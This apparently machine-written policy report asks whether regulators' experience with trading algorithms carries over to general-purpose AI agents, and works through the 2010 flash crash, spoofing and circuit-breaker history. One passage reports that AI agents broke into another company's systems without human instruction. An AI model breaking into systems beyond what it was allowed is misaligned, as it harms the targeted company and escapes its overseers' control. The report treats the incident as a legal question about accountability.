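# Does regulating trading algorithms prepare regulators for general-purpose AI agents?

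## Narrow algorithms, general agents and what it means for a regulator to learn

In algorithmic trading, computer programs decide whether to buy or sell a financial instrument, and when, at what price and in what quantity. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. Financial regulators have supervised such programs through a series of crashes and software failures since 1987, so they have longer experience of supervising automated decisions than most other public bodies.

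A general-purpose AI agent is a newer kind of software that takes a goal in everyday language and chooses its own steps toward it, in a brokerage account or almost anywhere else a computer can act. Whether experience with trading algorithms prepares regulators for these agents depends a lot on what regulators could see and control when they oversaw the algorithms. The path of a single order shows most of this.

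### The path of an order

When a customer taps "buy" in a brokerage app, the order goes first to the broker, not straight to a stock exchange. FINRA's *How Online Stock Trading Works*, a guide from the industry body that supervises American brokers, follows an order for 25 shares of a listed company. The broker checks the order against the law and its own policies, then decides where to send it. Software usually does all of this, according to FINRA's *Lifecycle Infographic* (2025).

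The broker can fill the order itself or pass it to one of three kinds of venue. An exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange, brings many buyers and sellers together and displays their prices publicly. An alternative trading system also matches buyers with sellers but does not police them, and some of these systems, known as dark pools, display no prices. A wholesaler is a dealer that fills other brokers' orders, often from its own inventory. Trades at any of these venues must be reported after they happen, and this includes trades in dark pools, according to FINRA's *Where Do Stocks Trade?*

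After the trade, the customer gets a confirmation. A clearing firm then compares the two sides' records and has one business day to settle the trade by exchanging the shares for money. But a large order may fill only in part, a trading halt may stop an order, and the price may move while an order is on its way to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tells investors that none of its rules requires execution within a set time.

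A large investor, such as a pension fund with a million shares to sell, would push the price down if other traders saw the whole order, so a program splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders and sends them to the market over hours or days. Some clients also use direct electronic access, in which a broker lets a client send orders to the venue under the broker's own trading code. These orders may go through the broker's systems or, in the variant called sponsored access, bypass them.

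The broker's place between customer and market gives regulators a point at which to require a pre-trade control, an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market. Investigators can use an audit trail, a time-stamped record of orders and trades, to work out afterwards who did what and in which order.

### What counts as algorithmic or high-frequency trading

European law has the most exact definition of algorithmic trading. Under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities markets, trading is algorithmic when a computer "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with little or no human intervention. ESMA's *Article 4 Definitions*, which reproduces the directive's text, lists such parameters as whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to handle it afterwards. The definition excludes software that only routes orders to a venue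 or only processes trades already made.

ESMA spends several pages of its briefing on which programs count as trading algorithms. A program that alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count, provided the trader then places the order without an algorithm, but a program that sets the order's quantity does, even if a trader must approve every order before it is sent. ESMA is this precise because a firm that does not recognise a piece of software as an algorithm will not report it, test it or put controls around it.

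High-frequency trading is the fastest part of algorithmic trading. The EU definition has three elements: equipment that cuts delay, such as a firm's computers placed beside the exchange's; a system that starts, routes or executes individual orders without a human; and a high rate of messages, meaning orders, quotes and cancellations. In the British version of the rule, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 19 High frequency algorithmic trading technique*, an average of at least two messages a second in a single instrument can count as a high rate. The United States had no equivalent definition in 2014, when the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, a briefing for members of Congress, called it a broad term "without a precise legal or regulatory definition".

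American regulators had nonetheless noticed high-frequency trading before the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) invited public comment on the practice that January, and the comment period closed on 21 April, fifteen days before the crash. Ten years later, the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types might make periods of stress worse. This makes supervision harder, because an algorithm's good behaviour in calm markets is weak evidence of how it will behave under stress.

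### Who oversees it

The United States splits the work by product. The SEC regulates the markets in shares and other securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and most other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The SEC also oversees bodies with delegated powers. One of these, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), supervises brokers and runs dozens of surveillance programs that search trading data for misconduct. Exchanges, which must register with the SEC, are also regulators of a sort because they set rules of conduct for their members.

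The split leaves gaps. According to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, a trade-press article on the SEC's 2020 report, one private company could see most trading in US government bonds and in futures on them, but no regulator could. Another gap concerns the regulatory perimeter, the line between the firms and activities a regulator has power over and those it does not. In June 2014, four years after the flash crash, some high-frequency trading firms were still unregistered, and the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, announced a proposal to make them register.

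Britain divides the regulation of algorithmic trading by purpose. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave and whether markets work fairly. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and the largest investment firms, and its rules on their algorithmic trading date from January 2018. Both regulators kept the European wording after Britain left the EU, and the definition of *algorithmic trading* in the FCA handbook's glossary differs from the directive's in little more than layout.

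In the EU, national authorities such as the Autoriteit Financiële Markten in the Netherlands do the daily supervision. ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, tries to make their supervision consistent. It often relies on nonbinding tools, as it described the February briefing when publishing it to support the national authorities (ESMA, 2026). Public regulators and industry bodies with delegated powers all count as oversight bodies here, because they write rules, supervise compliance or enforce the rules.

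### Narrow algorithms and general-purpose agents

The program that cuts up the pension fund's order is a narrow algorithm, meaning software that does one kind of task by fixed or tightly bounded rules. A general-purpose agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, that takes a goal stated in ordinary language and chooses its own actions across many kinds of software to pursue it. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes three generations of automation, with narrow algorithms in the first and general-purpose agents in the third. Firms first automated rules, such as those for splitting orders. They then automated predictions, using machine-learning models to forecast a price or score a borrower while a person still made the decision. Agents automate the whole workflow, from gathering information to acting on it.

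The most visible difference is the range of actions. An order-splitting program can do little more than place, change and cancel orders at the venues to which its owner has connected it. An agent's range depends on its tools. With access to a browser, an email account, a code editor and a brokerage login, the same agent can read company filings, write a forecasting program, send messages and trade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that one underlying model can present very different risks in different settings, so a supervisor learns little from knowing which model a firm uses. They contrast an AI adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars.

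General agents also differ from narrow algorithms in their goals. A narrow algorithm gets numerical instructions, such as to sell a million shares by the close and never below a certain price. Anyone with the records can check whether it complied. An agent may receive an instruction such as "keep my savings safe, but buy if technology shares get cheap", and it has to interpret "safe" and "cheap" before it can act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank systems that can interpret vague objectives and generate their own goals highest on their scale of goal complexity. When an instruction is vague, a customer and broker can agree on every fact about a trade and still dispute whether the agent had permission to make it.

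Much of a narrow algorithm's behaviour can be listed in advance. ESMA treats an algorithm as something tied to particular instruments, venues or strategies, and says that these practical limits allow supervisors to examine it. However, many simple programs trading with one another can produce results that none of their designers foresaw. An agent's behaviour is hard to list in advance even when it acts alone. A definition by the AI researchers Shavit and colleagues, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, has agents working toward goals "without their behavior having been specified in advance". FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, took a similar view in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post of January 2026. He wrote that agents act without predefined rules and may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. He also reported that brokers were beginning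 to explore agents for several purposes, including executing trades.

Responsibility is harder to assign for an AI agent than for a trading algorithm. In the EU, a trading firm is fully responsible for any algorithm it uses, whether it wrote the algorithm or bought it from a specialist, and must understand and control its design, testing and operation. With an agent, one company trains the language model, a second may attach the tools, a broker supplies the account and the customer supplies the goal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, was compiled partly because it was unclear who develops the most influential ones. FINRA's rules are meant to be technology-neutral, but they bind its member firms, and a company that trains a model is not necessarily a member. After retail brokers such as Robinhood opened accounts to AI agents, Democrats on a House committee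 pressed the SEC on this and other issues. Their inquiry named "the accountability of AI developers" as a serious concern, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

Trading programs that learn from data fall somewhere between narrow algorithms and general agents, and Gong notes that a single firm may run all three generations in one workflow. He expects most financial agents in the near term to work under human supervision and within set limits. The legal categories do not match the technical ones. MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading covers an agent that picks the price or quantity of an order, just as it covers an order-splitter.

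### What it means for a regulator to learn

Regulatory learning here means taking four steps after an event: detect it, explain it, change a rule or practice, and test whether the change works. Detection means knowing that something went wrong, preferably soon and from the regulator's own data. An explanation has to trace the causes and rule out other accounts. The change may be a new rule or only a new supervisory practice. Testing requires evidence that the change does what its designers intended, which can come from a drill, a comparison of firms or the next market disruption. Regulators can skip a step, for example by rewriting a rule before anyone has explained the event, or stall after one, for example by explaining the event well and changing nothing.

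Europe's response to a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets gives an idea of how long regulators take to learn. Two years after the crash, ESMA and the national authorities reviewed investment firms' pre-trade controls. The rules already required these controls, so the review partly tested an earlier change. It found that most firms had them, but that practices differed between firms and were "not always robust". ESMA published guidance on the weak points in February 2026. The guidance is not binding, and only another review or another crash would show whether it works. This report assesses every case from 1987 to 2026 by the same four steps and the time each one took.

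A lesson learned from one technology transfers to another only if the conditions it depended on are still present. For example, a check that blocks any order above a set value works if every order passes through it and harmful orders are likely to be unusually large. Anyone who wants to rely on such a check for a new kind of software has to consider the two conditions separately, because one may hold where the other fails.

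A regulator has false confidence when it believes its tools cover a new technology but the conditions that made those tools work are absent. This belief can last a long time, because a tool that no longer works looks the same as one that does until something goes wrong. A regulator that makes the opposite mistake, assuming nothing carries over, will discard methods that still work or delay harmless products while it develops new methods. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see both dangers in applying one standard to very different agents, which they say creates "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps".

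Some of the conditions are technical, like the check that every order must pass, and others are legal. Many American rules against fraud and manipulation depend on scienter, the knowledge or intent of the person who broke them. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without any human telling them to. That September, the lawyer Joseph Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything could stand in for scienter if no person is behind a financial crime. Rules that depend on intent were written on the assumption that there would always be a person to question. So for each tool that regulators built around trading algorithms, we need to establish whether it worked, what made it work, and whether that condition still holds for a general-purpose agent.

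## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: how regulators explained it and what they missed

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent and then recovered, and no news accounted for either move. Staff at the CFTC and the SEC put much of the blame on a program that split a large sell order into many small ones. They reported no malfunction. The program had sold as its owner told it to, so they had to explain how it could still help to empty a very busy market of buyers. Their explanation has held up fairly well, but they missed a trader who was filling the same market with orders he meant to cancel. He carried on for almost five more years.

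### The afternoon

The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies, or about $55,000 that day. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. It trades only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and share prices in New York usually follow it within milliseconds.

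Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the Dow Jones share index was down more than 300 points by early afternoon. The fullest official account is the final report by CFTC and SEC staff. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. According to the staff, liquidity was already thinning, meaning fewer orders were waiting to trade. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Its algorithm was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-Mini position since the start of the year.

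At first, high-frequency traders and other short-term dealers bought some of the program's contracts, and investors who meant to keep them bought others. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-Minis and sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market. The short-term dealers did not want to hold their contracts for long and soon tried to sell them, often to one another.

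By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The E-Mini lost nearly 5 percent in the last three and a half minutes of the fall. Shortly before the low, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. At 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the amount that morning. CME's software then paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, because the next trades would have set off a chain of automatic sales. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

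Many individual shares kept falling. Some investors had placed stop-loss orders, which turn into sales once the price drops to a set level, and these orders now reached a market with few buyers. Some sales went through at stub quotes, which are absurd prices, such as a cent a share, that dealers post only to meet a formal duty to quote. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a separate study also called *The Flash Crash*, repeat two of the best-known examples. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

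Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, and exchanges later cancelled them. About 86 percent of securities never fell 10 percent below their 2:40 price, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The agencies' staff were unsure why the rest fell further. One theory was that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares to give buyers time to arrive, orders went to other venues with even fewer buyers, though some people thought the slowdown had helped. By 3:08 the E-Mini was almost back to where it had started.

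### How trading among others sped up the sale

Limiting a sale to 9 percent of trading volume slows it down when the market is quiet and speeds it up when the market is busy, whatever the reason for the extra trading. The limit looks cautious because traders generally assumed that a seller who stayed a small part of the market would move the price less, and that high volume was what an explanation quoted in Benefits Canada called "a reasonable proxy for better liquidity".

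The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if 50,000 contracts trade in one minute, it sells 4,500 in the next. It sells the same amount whether pension funds bought those contracts or fast traders passed the same few thousand around. Suppose it sells 4,500 contracts to one fast trader, who sells them to a second, who sells them to a third. The market records 13,500 contracts of volume, although no long-term investor has bought anything. The two resales account for 9,000 of those contracts, so they cause the program to sell 810 more in the following minute.

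A small model shows how far this can go. Let other trading be a steady 50,000 contracts a minute, and let fast traders resell each of the program's contracts *k* times within the minute. Then:

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (50,000 + (1 + *k*) × this minute's sales)

With no resales, the program settles at about 4,900 contracts a minute. With five resales of each contract, that rate doubles to about 9,800, although there are no more long-term buyers. With eleven, each contract sold creates enough volume for the program to sell another 1.08 a minute later, so sales keep growing until the order is complete. The real program averaged only about 2,600 contracts a minute before the low, and real traders do not resell on a schedule. But the model shares the real rule's flaw, which is that the speed of the sale depends on how often contracts change hands, not on how many people want to keep them.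 A minimum price would have stopped the sale once the market fell below it, whatever the volume.

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), an economist's blog post, drew attention to this loop as soon as the report came out. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, compared the trading between dealers to a tennis rally, which can last a long time before anyone wins the point. His economists called it "hot potato volume", according to a speech that the brokerage Themis Trading quoted on its blog. There were not enough buyers for the large order who would hold the contracts for more than a few seconds.

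### The exchange's objection

The CFTC's list of official documents, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, dates the final report 30 September 2010, 147 days after the crash. The next day, CME Group, which owns the exchange, disputed the report's emphasis on the fund's 75,000-contract order. It noted that the order made up only 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million contracts traded on 6 May. The fund accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. CME Group called the order a legitimate hedge, entered in small pieces. The company was defending its own market as well as a customer, and wrote that its markets had "functioned properly" all day.

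CME Group's figures are compatible with the staff's. A program that had sold 35,000 contracts by the low still had 40,000 to sell during the recovery, a little more than half of its total. The 5 percent figure also fits the 9 percent rule, because the program based its sales on the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from 50,000 contracts one minute to 100,000 the next, the program sells 4,500, or 4.5 percent of the new volume. Its share of the market can therefore shrink as trading speeds up, so that share is a poor guide to the pressure it puts on prices.

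The 1.3 percent figure has a different problem. The day's volume counts a contract again every time somebody resells it, including in the hot potato trading, and it covers hours when the fund was not selling. It would be better to compare the size of the sale with the number of contracts buyers were willing to hold at the time.

Other critics questioned whether the program had pushed prices down. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately and only waited for buyers. But Kirilenko and colleagues note that the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the fund's own trading records and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. The other half were limit orders, which set a minimum price.

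### What the trading records showed

Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun could make the better comparison because they had the CFTC's records of every E-Mini trade in daytime hours from 3 to 6 May. The records covered more than 15,000 accounts and identified the account on each side of every trade. They first looked for short-term dealers, which they defined as accounts that traded often but held little, ending the day with a position of no more than 5 percent of their volume on average. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the others as market makers. Because they sorted the dealers by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, they could test whether the same accounts acted differently on 6 May.

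Second by second, the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in much the same way during the fall as on the earlier days, but the market makers' pattern changed. All the short-term dealers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, whereas long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts during the fall than long-term buyers bought. Other traders, probably including the arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time, bought most of the difference.

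That gap of 33,944 is close to the 35,000 contracts the program sold in the same minutes. Without the program, long-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced if everyone else had traded as they did. Other people would have traded differently in a calmer market, so the comparison does not prove that the program caused the crash. But it shows why a sale worth 1.3 percent of the day's volume could be far too large for the dealers to absorb.

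A 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the selling. The version that a journal accepted in 2016 puts more emphasis on the finding that these traders did not change their behaviour. Both findings can be true, because a program that always sells soon after it buys does little harm while plenty of others are buying but can deepen a fall when they are not. A supervisor who looked only for a program that had malfunctioned or changed its strategy would probably have considered these traders normal.

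However, the study is not an independent check on the official report, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the staff based part of that report on the study's first version. The study's records also covered only completed trades, so Kirilenko and colleagues could not see orders that were placed and then cancelled.

### The trader who cancelled his orders

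Navinder Sarao placed and cancelled many orders. He traded from London through a company with no other employees. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged him with manipulating the price of the E-Mini through spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) explains how the scheme worked. From June 2009 Sarao had an ordinary trading program modified, and one function he requested was "cancel if close". The new version placed four to six large sell orders at once, usually at least three price steps above the lowest asking price. Other traders could see these orders because the exchange displays ten price levels on each side of the market. When the market moved, the program moved the orders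 with it, so they stayed visible but almost never traded. They averaged 504 contracts each, against 7 for everyone else's orders. The appearance of heavy selling was meant to push the price down. Sarao sold before the drop and bought back at a lower price. He then bought more and sold it as the price recovered after he had cancelled the orders.

On 6 May Sarao ran the program continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m., with sell orders for 3,000 contracts and later 3,600. These orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the book, and he or his program replaced or changed them more than 19,000 times. When he cancelled them at 2:40, they almost equalled all the buy orders combined. The steepest part of the fall began a minute or two later. Sarao also placed 135 other large orders by hand between 1:33 and 2:45, and cancelled 132 of them.

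The US criminal complaint against Sarao puts his profit on 6 May 2010 at about $879,000. It alleges that he changed orders for more than 20 million contracts that day, while the rest of the market combined changed orders for fewer than 19 million, according to extracts in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* (2015).

Investigators missed Sarao, who changed more orders than the rest of the market combined, perhaps partly because of where they looked first. In the twelve days before their preliminary report, CFTC staff concentrated on the ten accounts with the largest bought positions and the ten with the largest sold positions. This is a sensible way to find a fund that is selling 75,000 contracts, but Sarao normally ended the day with no position, and his largest orders did not trade. Staff did notice that sell orders far outnumbered buy orders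 from 2:30 to 2:45, an imbalance to which he was contributing.

Themis Trading, a frequent critic of regulators, argued that Sarao would have been easy to find because every order on the exchange carries a code for the trader who entered it, and the code would have linked all of his orders. If that is right, the necessary data existed, but somebody still had to search it for cancelled orders. The stock market did have a shortage of data, which the SEC later tried to remedy with the Consolidated Audit Trail, but all E-Mini trading took place on one exchange with one set of records.

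Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*. Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation* reports that a court banned him from trading and ordered him to pay a $25.7 million penalty and give up $12.9 million in gains. The CFTC (2016) announced that in the civil case he admitted manipulating the E-Mini on at least twelve days, including 6 May 2010. In doing so, he did not admit that he caused the crash. When the charges became public, the CFTC (2015) alleged only that he had contributed to the market conditions that led to it.

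### Whether the explanations conflict

Aldrich and colleagues doubt that Sarao mattered much. They had data on every change to the E-Mini's order book, to the millisecond, including the cancelled orders that Kirilenko and colleagues lacked. Using 34 days from 2010 and 2011, they tested whether extra sell orders at various price levels were followed by a price fall within five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts at the levels Sarao used was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The E-Mini fell about 500 basis points just before its low on 6 May. When the researchers left that day out of the sample, they could no longer distinguish the effect from chance. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, and found the staff's explanation consistent with the data.

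The estimate by Aldrich and colleagues is weaker evidence against a small contribution from Sarao's orders than against a large one. Sarao kept his orders in the book for 143 minutes, during which the E-Mini fell 3.6 percent. If the estimated effect repeated every five seconds, it would account for roughly 0.3 percentage points of that fall. The estimate is also an average over 34 days, so it may understate the effect of such orders on a day when traders were already nervous. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out an indirect effect, in which programs read the imbalance deep in the order book and other traders then left the market.

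The three explanations are mostly compatible. The fund's program supplied an unusual amount of selling, fast traders passed the contracts around without absorbing many of them, and Sarao made the supply of sell orders look larger than it was. None of these was enough by itself. According to the preliminary report, the fund and others had carried out hedges of similar size before, and Sarao used his program on at least 442 trading days, almost all of which passed without a crash. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton took a similar view when the final report came out, before anyone had named Sarao, writing in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010).

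The main disagreement is over how much Sarao contributed to the crash. If it would not have happened without him, the official explanation left out a necessary cause. The evidence so far suggests that it would have happened anyway, and it supports the staff's account better than the idea that one London trader caused the crash. But nobody can rerun the afternoon without him, and outside researchers do not have the code of the other programs that were trading.

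The recovery is harder to explain than the fall. CME Group credited its five-second pause, which it said gave buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues point to a change in the data feed at about the same time. Reports of trades in SPY had been arriving later and later since the crash began, so traders were seeing stale prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to mark the reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The researchers call this preliminary, and the delay may have been only a symptom of heavy trading. They also found that prices in Chicago and New York stayed out of line for several minutes after the pause. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence that pauses work than it first appears.

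### The record on the four steps

The crash itself was obvious to regulators, and they found the large seller quickly. Their preliminary report's account of this trader cites testimony that Gensler gave to Congress on 11 May, five days after the crash. Regulators did not detect Sarao until 2015.

The preliminary report of 18 May offered working hypotheses and found no evidence of a typing error, computer hacking or terrorism. The full explanation took another four and a half months. The delay is understandable, because staff had to reconstruct millions of trades from records that were "neither standardized nor fully automated", but a second crash could easily have happened before they finished. Later research has supported their account of the fund's sale and the shortage of buyers, but their explanation was incomplete because it did not identify the spoofing.

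The first rule changes came before regulators had explained the crash. On 20 May, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said that exchanges were already preparing pauses in the trading of single stocks while the investigation continued. This order was reasonable, because a circuit breaker can interrupt a sudden fall whatever its cause. Rules on how a program may sell, or how long an order must stay in the book, depend much more on knowing the cause. A Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee made wider recommendations in February 2011, nine months after the crash.

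An explicit federal ban on spoofing took effect in July 2011, but it did not stop Sarao. He had been running his program for at least a year by then, and he kept spoofing for nearly four more years. According to the CFTC, he was still doing it when the agency filed its complaint, which charged him under the ban for all his spoofing since July 2011.

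## Trading halts, rewritten after each crash from 1987 to 2020

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading in one security or the whole market after a set price move. American exchanges have had one for the whole stock market since 1988. It did not trip during the flash crash, and in May 2010 the exchanges prepared pauses for single shares as well. Exchanges and regulators have rewritten the market-wide rule repeatedly, usually after it stopped the market needlessly or failed to stop it.

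### The crash of 1987 and the first breakers

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent, a record for one day. According to the magazine Financial History (2018), John Phelan, head of the New York Stock Exchange, told Leo Melamed of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange that morning that he was seeing "'sell' orders like never before". Some of the selling came from portfolio insurance. Pension funds that used this technique followed a formula for selling stock-index futures as share prices fell, and sold more the further prices fell. One fund can limit its losses this way, but when many large funds follow similar formulas, each fund's sales push prices down and cause the others to sell. The fund's program in 2010 sold faster when volume rose rather than when prices fell, but its selling could also lead to more selling.

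By midday on 20 October the markets had almost stopped working. Exchanges halted trading in many individual shares for lack of buyers, and several options and futures exchanges suspended all trading without coordinating. There were rumours that clearing houses were in trouble. This account comes from a staff report for the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), which brings together the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC.

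President Reagan set up the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms under Nicholas Brady, a former senator. It finished in 60 days, and Reagan received its report on 8 January 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988). The task force (1988) argued that trading stops in a bad enough crash whatever the rules say, so it preferred planned halts, coordinated across markets, to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

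The SEC approved the first circuit breakers on 19 October 1988, exactly a year after the crash. Shares, options and index futures would stop trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points. At the time these were falls of about 12 and 19 percent.

### A trigger that shrank

A trigger set in points represents a smaller percentage drop as the index rises. A 250-point fall is 12 percent when the Dow is near 2,100, but only 4.1 percent when it is near 6,100. The President's Working Group foresaw this in 1988 and expected quarterly reviews to keep the triggers near 12 and 20 percent, but the exchanges left them at 250 and 400 points for more than eight years.

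Regulators noticed the error well before it did any harm. By 1995 the SEC and the CFTC were worried about the triggers, and in 1996 they pressed the exchanges to raise them. The SEC wanted halts only for falls of "historic proportions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. Early in 1997 the exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points. The SEC approved the change but maintained that they were still too low.

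The circuit breaker first halted trading on 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54 percent, and trading stopped for half an hour. After it resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which triggered a second halt at 3:30 and closed the market half an hour early. The next day the Dow rose 4.7 percent.

The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997*, which chairman Arthur Levitt had his staff prepare, reconstructs the two days and measures how the halts affected prices. Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that the first halt had been unnecessary. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, brokers were not short of cash, and most traders had waited for the market to reopen. Half of the S&P 500 shares listed in New York were trading again within two minutes of the reopening. The SEC told Congress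 that markets "operate best when they are open".

In April 1998 the exchanges changed the triggers to declines of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and recalculated their point values every quarter. To avoid another early close, they also decided that a 10 percent fall at or after 2:30 p.m. would no longer halt trading.

### Why nothing tripped in May 2010

The Dow was down about 9 percent at the low of the flash crash, just short of the new 10 percent trigger. Trading would not have halted even at 10 percent, because the steep fall came between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., when the 1998 rule no longer allowed a halt at that level. The exchanges had added that exception to correct the failure of 1997. A rule based on an index also could not protect an individual share, such as Accenture, that collapsed while most others did not.

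The SEC approved two replacements on 31 May 2012. The first was a new market-wide breaker based on the S&P 500, a broader index than the Dow. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market for the day. The exchanges, FINRA and advisers from large trading firms reviewed these thresholds in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They wrote that the industry had decided "in effect, to split the difference" between triggers that had proved too low in 1997 and too high in 2010.

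### How limit up-limit down works

The second replacement, limit up-limit down (LULD), applies to individual shares. Exchanges may not execute trades outside price bands set a fixed percentage above and below a reference price. The reference price is the average price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes, but it changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the bands are 5 percent either side for large companies and many exchange-traded funds, and 10 percent for most other shares, with wider bands for shares priced at $3 or less.

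For example, a share with a reference price of $100 and bands of 5 percent can trade from $95 to $105. If sellers use up all the higher bids and the lowest offer drops to $95, a limit state begins and lasts for up to 15 seconds. If buyers take the shares on offer at $95, or the sellers cancel, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on every venue. It then reopens the share with an auction, which gathers orders and matches them at a single price. If that price is $92, it becomes the new reference price, and the bands move to $87.40 and $96.60.

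The 15-second wait is meant to distinguish a momentary shortage of buyers from a real change in price. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states but only 10,763 pauses, so trading usually continued without a pause.

The bands limit the speed of a fall more than its size. If the $100 share drops steadily by $1 a minute, its five-minute average stays about $2.50 above the latest price. Even if the reference price lags by a further 1 percent, the share stays above its lower band, so it could lose a tenth of its value in ten minutes without a pause. But a sudden collapse like Accenture's in 2010, from about $40 a share, would now trigger a limit state near $38.

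### The halts of 24 August 2015

The first severe test of these bands came on Monday 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling before the American market opened. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the summary of an SEC staff research note on the day. SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close, was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 and had climbed back past its opening price by 9:40. Exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Those products averaged more than three halts each, and the other 80 percent of exchange-traded products had none.

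An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares or other assets, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Arbitrage normally keeps the two prices close together. If the fund trades at $70 while its basket is worth $100, a dealer can buy the fund and sell the basket. To do this safely, the dealer has to know what the basket is worth and be able to trade both the fund and the basket. This was difficult on 24 August. The New York Stock Exchange, whose staff help open shares by hand on volatile days, had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86 percent by 9:45. These shares did trade on other venues, but there were few orders near the current price. For exchange-traded products, the displayed quantity of orders was more than 90 percent below normal.

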